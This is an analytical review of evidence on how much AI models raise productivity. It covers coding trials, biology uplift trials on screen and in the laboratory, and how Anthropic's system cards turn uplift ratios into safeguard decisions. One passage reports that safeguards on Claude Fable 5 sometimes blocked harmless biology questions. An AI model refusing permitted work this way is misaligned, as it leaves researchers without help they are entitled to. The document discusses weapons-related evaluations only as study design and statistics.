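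Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed 718 firms as they adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, code review was the obstacle because reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a similar pattern, in which developers with AI write much more code but do not release as much new software.

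Suppose a change to a program takes six hours to write and four to review. If an agent halves the writing time but adds an hour of review, the total falls from ten hours to eight. Writing is twice as fast, but the team finishes only 25% more changes per hour of work. A laboratory trial that measures only the time until the code passes its tests would not count the extra hour of review.

Chen and Stratton did not assign the tools at random, so firms that adopted early may have differed in other ways. Their study also covers agents older than the best current ones. The review bottleneck may shrink as models improve, because better code should need less review, or it may grow if developers submit changes faster than colleagues can read them.

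Current tools can clearly do more than those of 2022 to 2025. The capability tests are better evidence of this than the flat line, but they don't show how much more a company will produce. A current agent is likely to have a larger effect on tasks with checkable answers than the old pooled average, and a smaller effect on finished software than on writing code.

### When agents do whole tasks

The trials so far measured how much faster a person works with AI than without it. This speedup becomes a poor measure once the person only gives instructions and checks the result. If a ten-hour task then takes ten minutes of human time, the speedup is 60-fold. Cutting the human time to five minutes doubles the speedup to 120-fold but saves the developer only five more minutes.

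What matters more is how often the agent succeeds and what happens when it fails. If a failed attempt means that the developer has to do the whole task by hand, the average human time is:

human time = instructions + checking + (1 − success rate) × time to do the task by hand

The table uses a ten-hour task with half an hour of instructions and an hour of checking.

| Agent's success rate | Average human time | Speedup |
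|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 80% | 3.5 hours | 2.9 |
| 95% | 2.0 hours | 5.0 |

The formula assumes that checking catches every failure. An unnoticed fault does more harm than having to redo the task, so a fast agent with hidden faults can be worse than no agent. One developer can also run several agents at once. If each task still takes two hours but the developer supervises four at a time, output quadruples with no change in the time per task, at least until checking takes up the whole day.

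Whole-task tests measure the success rate directly, and they suggest that some work still needs people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. This result does not contradict a large gain from assistance, because an agent that falls short of that standard can still save a colleague hours on a first draft.

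Agents also change which tasks people do. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguished the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, and showed that the three can differ widely. Suppose a developer uses an agent to write documentation in one hour that would have taken ten by hand. The speedup on that task is tenfold, but if the documentation was not worth ten hours, the developer would not have written it without AI, and counting nine hours saved would overstate the benefit. Measuring only old tasks would understate the benefit, because it would leave out the documentation.

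Developers willing to work without AI in a control group are also becoming harder to find. METR has considered shorter experiments with higher pay, or assigning each developer to one condition for all their tasks. The second option would stop developers from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but more of them would refuse and the estimates would be noisier.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. In this pilot, Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model-training program. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

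That figure compares one AI model with another, so it cannot replace the 56% or the 19% from the earlier trials. It can help someone who already uses Opus 4.6 decide whether to upgrade, but only for similar work. In principle, researchers could link a series of such comparisons back to a trial with a no-AI group, but the errors would compound with each comparison. Also, a task hard enough to test the newest model may be too hard for most people to finish without AI.

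*we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes another way to keep a no-AI comparison. Researchers would estimate how long each of about 50 tasks would take without AI, then time people doing them with the latest agent, at an estimated cost of roughly $10,000 per model. If the no-AI estimates are double the true times, the measured speedup will also be double the true speedup. That error would affect every model equally, so the method would measure the growth of the benefit much better than its size.

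For AI developers, the question is now how much AI speeds up research as a whole, rather than single tasks. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as progress at about twice its earlier rate, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution to research. The coding trials used random assignment to estimate what would have happened without AI, but a whole company has no such comparison group, so METR's estimate depends on judgement.

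## Biology uplift trials: on-screen tasks and laboratory work

In biology, novices gained far more from AI on written and coding tasks than in the only large laboratory trial, though that trial was still too small to measure a moderate benefit. The gap is much like the one between programming exercises and ordinary software work.

### What an uplift trial compares

An uplift trial usually gives one group AI models and the internet, and the other group the internet alone. The choice of control group matters because published papers, videos and forums already teach a good deal of biology. Suppose 2% of novices complete a task with no help, 10% with the internet, and 12% with both the internet and AI. The success rate with both is six times the rate with no help, but only a fifth higher than the rate with the internet alone. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs the second comparison,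 because people would still have the internet if the model were withheld.

Internet-only control groups are becoming harder to run now that search engines display AI answers. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasional AI use, though excluding them did not change the conclusions. Comparison with an internet-only group measures the effect of AI as a whole. Measuring what a new model adds to those already available would require another group with access to older models.

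### The 2024 studies by RAND and OpenAI

The first public uplift studies tested planning rather than laboratory work. *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared small teams that had AI and the internet with teams that had only the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ measurably in viability.

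OpenAI's study, also from early 2024, had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students work individually, with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", according to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Walsh suggests that even this may overstate the effect, because the study tested whether people could find information, not whether they could use it.

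Critics objected to OpenAI's statistical correction. Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm, so a common correction for ten outcomes lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005. But this also makes a real effect easier to miss, a serious drawback in a study meant to give early warning. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because their models are far behind current ones.

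### The fourfold result on screen

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices in two groups. Ten people, mostly from the humanities and social sciences, answered about 200 questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long coding task each, with or without AI. Participants with AI could use several leading models from the first half of 2025. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

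The headline odds ratio of 4.16 has a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, so chance cannot plausibly explain the whole benefit. Novices with AI scored higher on seven of the eight benchmarks. But only ten people worked on the question sets, so the study is much better evidence about these questions than about how the benefit varies between novices. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which ordinary novices would lack. The largest gap, an average score of 0.778 with AI and 0.167 without, comes from a coding task that about 15 people attempted.

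The scoring also magnifies the ratio. On three benchmarks, participants had to identify every correct statement in a list. Suppose a list has five statements and a participant judges each one independently. If AI raises accuracy on each statement from 55% to 77%, the share of completely correct answers rises from 5% to 27%, close to the actual scores on a virology test (0.051 and 0.277). The ratio is 5.4 for complete answers but only 1.4 for single statements. The AI group also did better when Zhang and colleagues measured partial credit, so the scoring did not create the benefit.

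Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score. On the virology test, the novices scored 0.277 and the experts 0.222. The time limits favored the novices, who had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30. Still, the results show that a novice with AI and enough time can produce expert-level answers to difficult written questions.

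### The laboratory trial

Active Site, a nonprofit, ran the trial by Hong and colleagues from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, working without human guidance in a supervised laboratory and using low-risk materials. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician randomly assigned them to a group. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with their safety filters switched off.

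The trial had five tasks, and its registered main outcome was completing the three core ones. The assessors did not know who had used AI. The team lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial and replaced its planned significance test with one better suited to small numbers, but it made both changes before learning who was in which group. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members might prefer a low uplift estimate, helped fund the trial and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

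| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 |

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result in the last row, because so few people succeeded at several tasks. In the AI group, 14 people completed virus production and 12 completed cloning, but only four completed all three core tasks. In the internet group, nine completed virus production, 14 completed cloning and five completed all three.

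Cell culture came closest of the individual tasks to a significant difference (p = 0.059 on a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement). The gain was larger and significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions (80% against 63%, p = 0.025), but that comparison is no longer fully randomized.

The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked. That would almost never happen by chance if the steps were independent, but a person who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, so a few persistent participants could put their group ahead at every step. A model that accounts for the order of the steps gives an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

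To combine the evidence, Hong and colleagues fitted a model to all five tasks after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical new task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). This second estimate is above 1, even though the AI group had fewer successes, because the model treats AI's effects on different tasks as related, so results from the tasks where the AI group did better raise the estimate.

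That assumption is reasonable, and the model uses far more of the data than a comparison of four people with five. But the team had not planned this analysis before the trial, and the assumption would be wrong if AI helps with cell culture and not with cloning. The 1.42 is the best available estimate of the benefit, though the registered result is still null.

### What the trial could detect

The smallest effect that a trial can reliably detect depends on how often the control group succeeds. Call the true success rates p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, their average p̄, and the number of people in each group n. A trial with a one-sided 5% test has 80% power when:

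p₂ − p₁ = 1.645 × √[2p̄(1 − p̄)/n] + 0.84 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n]

The first term is the difference needed for significance, and the second is the extra margin that makes a significant result 80% likely. In the laboratory trial, p₁ was about 0.066 and n about 76. If p₂ is 0.20, the left side is 0.134 and the right side is 0.136, so the AI group's true success rate had to be about 20%, three times the control rate, for the trial to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The table repeats the calculation for other control rates.

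| Success without AI | Success with AI needed for 80% power | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 |
| 6.6% (actual) | 20% | 3.1 |
| 12% | 28% | 2.3 |
| 18.8% (planned) | 37% | 2.0 |
| 55% | 74% | 1.3 |

The formula is only approximate when successes are rare, but its results are fairly close to the team's own figures. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which 150 people would have been enough, but the tasks were much harder than they had expected from their pilot tests.

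With five successes in the control group, the AI group needed 13, or 2.6 times the control rate, for a significant result. If the true uplift is about 1.3, a trial like this can produce a significant result only if it greatly overestimates the uplift.

Larger trials are expensive. Detecting a true doubling of the 6.6% success rate with 80% power would take about 500 people, and detecting the modelled ratio of 1.32 would take about 4,000. Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote for METR (2026) that the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. Using a measure on which about half the control group succeeds could help more than adding participants, because a trial of the same size could then detect a much smaller relative gain. Progress through the steps of a task is one such measure, though someone worried about a finished biological weapon cares mainly about completion.

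### What forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median predictions for completing all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of the two |
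|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly expected too many successes in the AI group. With 4 successes among 77 people, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 2% to 13%, which excludes even the superforecasters' 16%. The trial is much weaker evidence against the uplift they expected. The interval for the risk ratio reaches 2.62, so a true ratio of 2.3 remains possible, though the data make it unlikely.

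Parry and colleagues conclude that superforecasters did best and virologists worst, which is right for the success rates. But the ratio implied by the virologists' two medians was the closest to both the trial's estimate and the model's. The virologists greatly overestimated what novices can do in a laboratory and expected AI to make only a modest difference. The differences between the groups are uncertain, especially because there were only 17 virologists.

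After learning the results, the forecasters predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7% of the AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the true rates were 11% with AI and 6.6% without, another trial of the same size would have only about a one in four chance of a significant result, so a second null result would not show that nothing had changed.

### The Los Alamos pilot

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory had the opposite problem, because novices could often complete its task. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience. Five used OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five used the internet alone. Three people with AI and one without succeeded at the three-day task on their first attempt.

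With five people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least as favourable to AI as this threefold difference about 26% of the time. If one person in the control group succeeds, the difference is statistically significant only if all five people in the AI group succeed. After a second attempt, four people had succeeded with AI and apparently two without. The paper gives the control total as three of five, but it reports only one success at the first attempt and one more at the second.

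Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial did not measure what people could do with only AI or the internet. If the control group needed more of this help, it may have hidden some of the benefit of AI.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should concentrate on how AI helps or hinders people instead of seeking statistical significance. They observed that an earlier version of ChatGPT with vision and speech repeatedly instructed volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model avoided this mistake, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down. Developers can use such details to decide what to fix or where to add safeguards, but a decision-maker cannot learn from them whether AI raises success by 10% or 200%.

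They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. If AI turns near-certain failure into frequent success, even a small trial would show a clear difference. But if the effect is moderate, researchers will have only a handful of successes to compare, as happened in the larger trial.

### Explaining the gap between screen and laboratory

The small size of the laboratory trial can explain why its result is uncertain, but probably not the whole gap between it and the on-screen result. If the on-screen odds ratio of 4.16 had applied to the core laboratory tasks, about 23% of the AI group would have completed them, or 17 or 18 people instead of four. On the logarithmic scale, the two odds ratios differ by about 2.3 standard errors, so chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. The odds ratio for cell culture, where success was common, was about 1.8,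 which is also roughly two standard errors below the on-screen figure. Odds ratios from such different tasks are not strictly comparable, but the benefit seems to have been smaller in the laboratory.

On-screen tasks could overstate practical help because they ask for written answers, which a language model can produce itself. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 81% of participants with AI reported getting direct answers to key questions, so their scores partly measured the model's knowledge. In a laboratory, people must also notice when something has gone wrong and carry out advice by hand. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration may teach practical skills better than text.

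Better information can still help when a task also requires practical skill. Suppose success requires finding the right method and carrying it out, and AI raises the chance of finding it from 20% to 80%. If 10% of people can carry it out, and this ability is unrelated to whether they find it, the overall success rate also quadruples, from 2% to 8%. The benefit disappears only if the people with the practical ability would have found the method without AI.

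The laboratory data give some support to this explanation. Participants with higher scores for non-verbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at cell culture, and people who succeeded at one task also tended to succeed at others. Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks. Only about two would have done so if success at cloning were unrelated to success at the others, even accounting for cell culture being a prerequisite for virus production. AI may therefore have added little for the most capable or persistent novices while helping others get further without finishing, though nobody has tested this directly.

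Inexperience with AI could also have hidden some of the benefit. Righetti argues that participants may be slow to learn how to use the models, and that outside developers may take months to build useful tools around them. In the AI group, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a problem. But people who used AI more did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, and participants' belief that AI was helping them fell over the eight weeks, so more practice alone might not have changed much. However, participants were not randomly assigned to use AI more or less, and those who were struggling may have asked it for more help.

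The models' mistakes are a stronger reason to expect more uplift today. The models often gave wrong answers on the cloning task, where the AI group requested materials sooner but was no quicker to request the correct ones. This was also the only task on which the AI group had a lower success rate. More accurate models could remove that obstacle even if the participants were no different.

Models have improved considerably since the mid-2025 trial. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran programs for laboratory robots and instruments, though researchers designed the experiments and operated the bench. Neither study estimated uplift, because neither compared novices with AI to novices without it. The 79-fold figure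 describes the procedure's output, not how many more people can complete it. But these results do make the mid-2025 trial a poor guide to the most that current systems can do.

The evidence therefore favours a modest practical benefit for novices in mid-2025, smaller than the on-screen result suggested and poorly measured. It doesn't support a fourfold uplift in the laboratory or the claim that AI gave novices no help. The uplift in late 2026 is probably larger than 1.42, but no published trial shows by how much.

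No independent group appears to have published a laboratory trial of AI assistance with experienced biologists, and the public evidence on this group comes mostly from written tasks, including AI developers' own tests. Experienced biologists might gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and recognise bad advice, or less because they have less to learn. Righetti considers such trials essential but expects them to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at original research is difficult to define. On established tasks, however, a trial with experts could detect a smaller effect than the novice trial, which needed a tripling. If half the experts succeed without AI, about 76 people in each group would be enough to detect a relative gain of around 40%.

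## Using uplift estimates in risk assessments

AI developers don't have time to wait for a trial big enough to settle how much their current models help with biology. METR notes that four new leading models came out while the 2025 laboratory trial was running. So developers run their own small trials and combine the results with other tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

### From a trial to a decision

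Researchers turn the results of an uplift trial into a ratio or a score and compare it with a threshold, usually set in advance. The developer then releases the model with ordinary safeguards, adds stricter ones, or withholds the model.

Anthropic has published the most complete series of such trials, in the system cards (safety documents) for its models. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial for Anthropic but none for the other six, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, apparently not counting OpenAI's early study of GPT-4.

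| Model tested | Participants | With model / internet only | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Novices | 8–10 in each group | Ratio of 2.8 or less acceptable, 5 or more a significant added risk | 2.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | Biologists with doctorates | 10 / 11 | Ratio above 2, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures | 1.97, with 5.8 failures |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | Biologists with doctorates | 12 / 6 | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures | 4.3 failures |

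All three trials tested written plans and used models with their safeguards removed. A critical failure is a mistake that would make the whole procedure fail.

### Claude Opus 4

Participants in the Opus 4 trial had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, all of which contained critical failures. Anthropic reports average scores of 25% ± 13% for the internet-only group and 63% ± 13% for the group with Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. A group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, a ratio of 1.70.

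The card does not define the ± figures, and the 95% interval for each ratio depends heavily on what they mean. The table shows the approximate intervals under three interpretations, assuming nine people in each group.

| Meaning of the ± figure | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
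| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need the stricter safeguards. The trial supports that conclusion well under the first reading, where the whole interval lies below 2.8, but not under the other two.

Another problem was that no model could have reached the upper threshold of 5, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of only 4.

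Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, which Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it so close to 2.8 that it could no longer confidently rule out the danger. It therefore applied AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic later described this decision as precautionary.

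The other evidence was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists found substantially increased risk in some parts of the process, and Opus 4 scored 0.83 on a long virology task, above the 0.80 threshold for concern. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well below the 27 that would have caused concern. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* questioned whether such tests supported the decision. Anthropic's rule required evidence that the model was safe enough, which a trial this small could not provide. The tests are weak evidence that Opus 4 was dangerous, but the rule did not require them to show that.

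### Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview

To assess Opus 4.5 for ASL-4, a higher level that covers help to more capable groups, Anthropic asked biologists to write a protocol for reconstructing a virus. Anthropic had registered a ratio above 2 between the assisted and control groups' scores as an important warning sign. The group with Opus 4.5 averaged 0.668, 1.97 times the control group's score.

The control group must therefore have averaged about 0.34, and the Opus 4.5 group would have reached a ratio of 2 if its average had been only 0.01 higher. On the 96-point marking scheme that Anthropic describes in a later card, that is about one point per person. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.13, the 95% interval would be roughly 1.5 to 2.5, so the trial could not show whether the true ratio was above or below 2. Anthropic also considered computational biology tests and specialists'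 attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and concluded that Opus 4.5 needed ASL-3 safeguards but not ASL-4.

Earlier trials of the same kind gave ratios of 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 1.82 for Opus 4. Part of the increase from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 may come from the extra time participants had, which was four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial. Anthropic was right to compare each group with the control group from the same trial. Dividing the Opus 4.5 score by the earlier control group's score would have given a ratio of about 2.4 and wrongly attributed the benefit of the extra days to the model.

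The Anthropic card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a similar trial in which each participant worked for 16 hours. Six biologists had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6 and twelve had Mythos Preview. Protocols written with Mythos Preview were significantly better than the control group's and averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, but none was complete. The Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6, more than the 5.6 that the card reports for the older Opus 4.5. With groups this small, chance can easily put two similar models in the wrong order.

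Anthropic presents the average scores in a chart, and one published reading of it is 0.64 with Mythos Preview and 0.37 without, a ratio of 1.7. With the same assumption about individual scores, the interval around that ratio would be about 1.3 to 2.3. *Section 2*, an online summary of the card, gives 0.27 for a control group, which would raise the ratio to 2.4. However, the chart also covers the Opus 4.5 trial, which had its own control group, so 0.27 may be that group's score.

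The threshold also changed between the two cards. An average of 4.3 critical failures would have met the Opus 4.5 threshold of fewer than 4.5, but the threshold for Mythos Preview was 1.8. Anthropic had warned that it might revise the figure, and there is a good argument for a stricter one. If all 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, the chance of a protocol with no critical failures would be less than 1% at an average of 4.3 and about 15% at an average of 1.8. Still, when the threshold changes between models, outsiders can't easily tell whether a model passed because of its abilities or because of the new standard.

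In this case, the change probably did not weaken the safeguards. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people make known weapons, and applied strong protections anyway. It also concluded that the model did not reach the level of concern for novel weapons. It based this mainly on specialists' opinion that the model's scientific judgement was poor, and used the trial as supporting evidence.

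### Practice since mid-2026

Anthropic now relies less on a single ratio. The June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 describes a chemistry trial with seven people using the model and only three using the internet. In another exercise, biologists worked with AI specialists to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without plant specialists outperformed all three teams with them. Anthropic calls this result its strongest evidence that the model might replace scarce expertise.

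Graders estimated that the teams' plans, which took 16 hours with AI, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without it. The average estimate was 72.5 days, which implies a speedup of about 36 times. But no team did the work without AI, so this figure combines a measured time with a guess and should not be used in a risk model as if it were a trial result.

In September, Anthropic asked specialists to rate Claude Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple search) to 4 (comparable to a world-leading expert). The median rating in biology was 2. In chemistry, two specialists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic "conservatively" treated the model as able to help with known weapons but decided it could not replace the experts needed for novel ones.

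*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees with that conclusion but criticises the evidence. It estimates that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and objects that no outside group checked the chemical and biological assessment. Expert ratings can capture things a score misses, such as whether a plan is practical, but they have no control group, so an expert has to imagine what the same work would have been like without the model.

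Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that are unlikely to change its risk assessment. Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than an existing model, and its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) lists only automated tests for biology. Omitting a trial leaves more effort for trials that matter more, which is reasonable as long as the new model is also no more capable in biology.

### How the prior can decide the matter

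The next example is invented. Suppose a trial estimates that a model makes people 2.5 times as successful, with a standard error of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The developer considers a true ratio above 5 dangerous. The 95% interval is:

exp(ln 2.5 ± 1.96 × 0.5) = 0.9 to 6.7

This interval includes both no uplift and a dangerous level of uplift. The developer also needs a prior to calculate the probability that the uplift is dangerous. The table applies the shrinkage formula to the logarithm of the ratio.

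| Prior | Estimate after the trial | 95% range | Chance that true uplift exceeds 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (every value equally likely on the log scale) | 2.5 | 0.9 to 6.7 | 8% |
| Centred on no uplift, spread 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 to 5.0 | 2.5% |
| Centred on 1.7, spread 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 to 4.1 | 0.6% |
| Centred on no uplift, spread 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.06% |

Every row uses the same trial, but the chance of danger is more than a hundred times as high in the first row as in the last. In the last row, the developer had put the chance of a ratio above 5 at only 0.06% before the trial. The trial hardly changed that figure, so the low chance of danger in that row came from the prior.

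A developer should therefore publish its prior and the reasons for it before seeing the results. The prior in the third row uses roughly the average ratio from the three expert trials reported with Opus 4.5, which is easier to defend than assuming no uplift, but it could still be too low for a much better model. A trial with four times as many people would halve the standard error, and the same estimate would then give a 0.3% chance of danger even with the flat prior.

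The chance that makes safeguards worthwhile depends on what each mistake would cost. If safeguards would prevent the harm completely, they are worth having when:

chance of danger × harm prevented > cost of safeguards

At 8%, the harm has to be at least 12 times the cost of the safeguards to justify them, and at 0.06%, about 1,800 times. A pandemic could easily be bad enough to justify cheap safeguards even at the lower figure, though perhaps not a ban on all help with biology.

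### The cost of each error

If a developer overestimates uplift, researchers may lose useful help for little gain in safety. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it acknowledged that the safeguards were stricter than ideal and sometimes blocked harmless requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to an older model. Neither source measures the lost work, so we can't use them to weigh it against the gain in safety.

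Exaggerated warnings can also damage credibility. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo reported that Anthropic's chief scientist thought new models might help terrorists make biological weapons. If larger trials repeatedly find less uplift than such warnings suggest, governments and the public may pay less attention to a later warning that is right. Reporting the interval and the reasons for caution along with the ratio would reduce this risk.

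Underestimating uplift could do far more harm, because a developer might release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. The easiest way to underestimate it is to treat a null result from a small trial as evidence of safety. The 2025 laboratory trial, for example, was too small to rule out a doubling of novices' success.

Whether a decision can be reversed also matters. METR suggests testing each release with quick benchmarks and running larger trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks. If a trial then finds more uplift than expected, a company that runs the model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards. It can't do this once people have downloaded the model, so an open release needs stronger evidence beforehand.

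### Should developers add safeguards before they have proof?

The case for precaution is largely that good safeguards can take months to build, so a developer that waits until a trial shows danger may have none ready. METR therefore argues that companies should develop safeguards early and decide in advance which results would require their use. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to make them block fewer harmless requests.

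Critics can reply that if safeguards depend on whether danger can be ruled out, weaker evidence makes stricter safeguards more likely. Halving the size of a trial widens the interval around the uplift estimate, which makes danger harder to rule out. In the extreme, a developer could justify any restriction by running no trial at all.

This objection is good against permanent restrictions but weaker against temporary, narrow safeguards. Anthropic called the Opus 4 measures "precautionary and provisional" and aimed them at a small set of weapons-related tasks. A developer can answer the rest of the objection by stating which result would let it relax the safeguards and running a trial large enough to produce that result. Without such a commitment, a provisional measure can easily become permanent.

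### Do novice trials test the wrong people?

Another criticism is that people with some expertise will benefit from a dangerous model before novices do, because they may lack only one or two skills. The Japanese group Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees. If novices begin to succeed only after experts have gained a lot, a novice trial will reveal the danger too late.

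Defenders of novice trials point out that novices far outnumber experts. If a country has 300 million people and 200,000 biologists with doctorates, and the same share of each group wants to cause mass harm, there are 1,500 times as many dangerous novices as dangerous biologists. AI could add more risk through novices even if each novice remained much less likely to succeed than a biologist. The argument is weaker if people who seriously plan such attacks tend to acquire training or recruit experts.

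Both groups therefore need testing. Anthropic has moved to testing biologists with doctorates, which partly answers the criticism, but its trials measured written protocols, not laboratory work, and the participants had no experience with biological weapons. The Mythos 5.1 card somewhat supports the concern about experts, since users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

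Expert trials are difficult because experts differ so much. Giving each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, would remove much of that variation from the comparison. If people's scores on the two tasks had a correlation of 0.7, 12 experts tested this way would give about as precise an estimate as 80 experts split between a group with AI and a group without. The researchers would need to vary the order of the tasks and choose tasks where doing the first doesn't help with the second.

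### Staff estimates of faster AI research

Risk reports also assess whether AI is speeding up AI development. Anthropic's current threshold is a sustained doubling, caused by AI, in the pace of its AI progress. Part of the evidence has come from asking employees how much the models help them.

To assess Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 technical staff, mostly chosen from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool. They tested the model on their own work for more than two hours and then estimated how much it increased their output. The median estimate was 2 times their usual output, and the mean was 3.2 times. Anthropic would treat the model as below its threshold if the median was under 3 times and fewer than half the staff thought the model could replace a junior researcher. None of them thought it could, so the model met both conditions. If the rule had used the mean, the productivity estimate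 would have been over the limit, and a few very high answers could have changed the result.

Heavy users probably benefit more from the model than other employees do, and they had no period without it for comparison. Programmers in the coding trials overestimated their own speed in some cases and underestimated it in others, and asking more people would not remove an error they all share.

Anthropic reported a productivity gain of about 4 times from Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company did not say what this meant. It could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. It could also mean that AI is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, which would be a much larger gain. Redwood Research guesses, with low confidence,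 that the gain under the second, stricter definition is about 1.55 times.

Even an accurate figure for staff productivity is not the pace of AI progress, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Redwood Research assumes that about two thirds of progress comes from research and the rest from larger training runs. If computing power stays fixed, its rough formula is:

pace of progress = ⅔ × (staff speedup)^0.55 + ⅓

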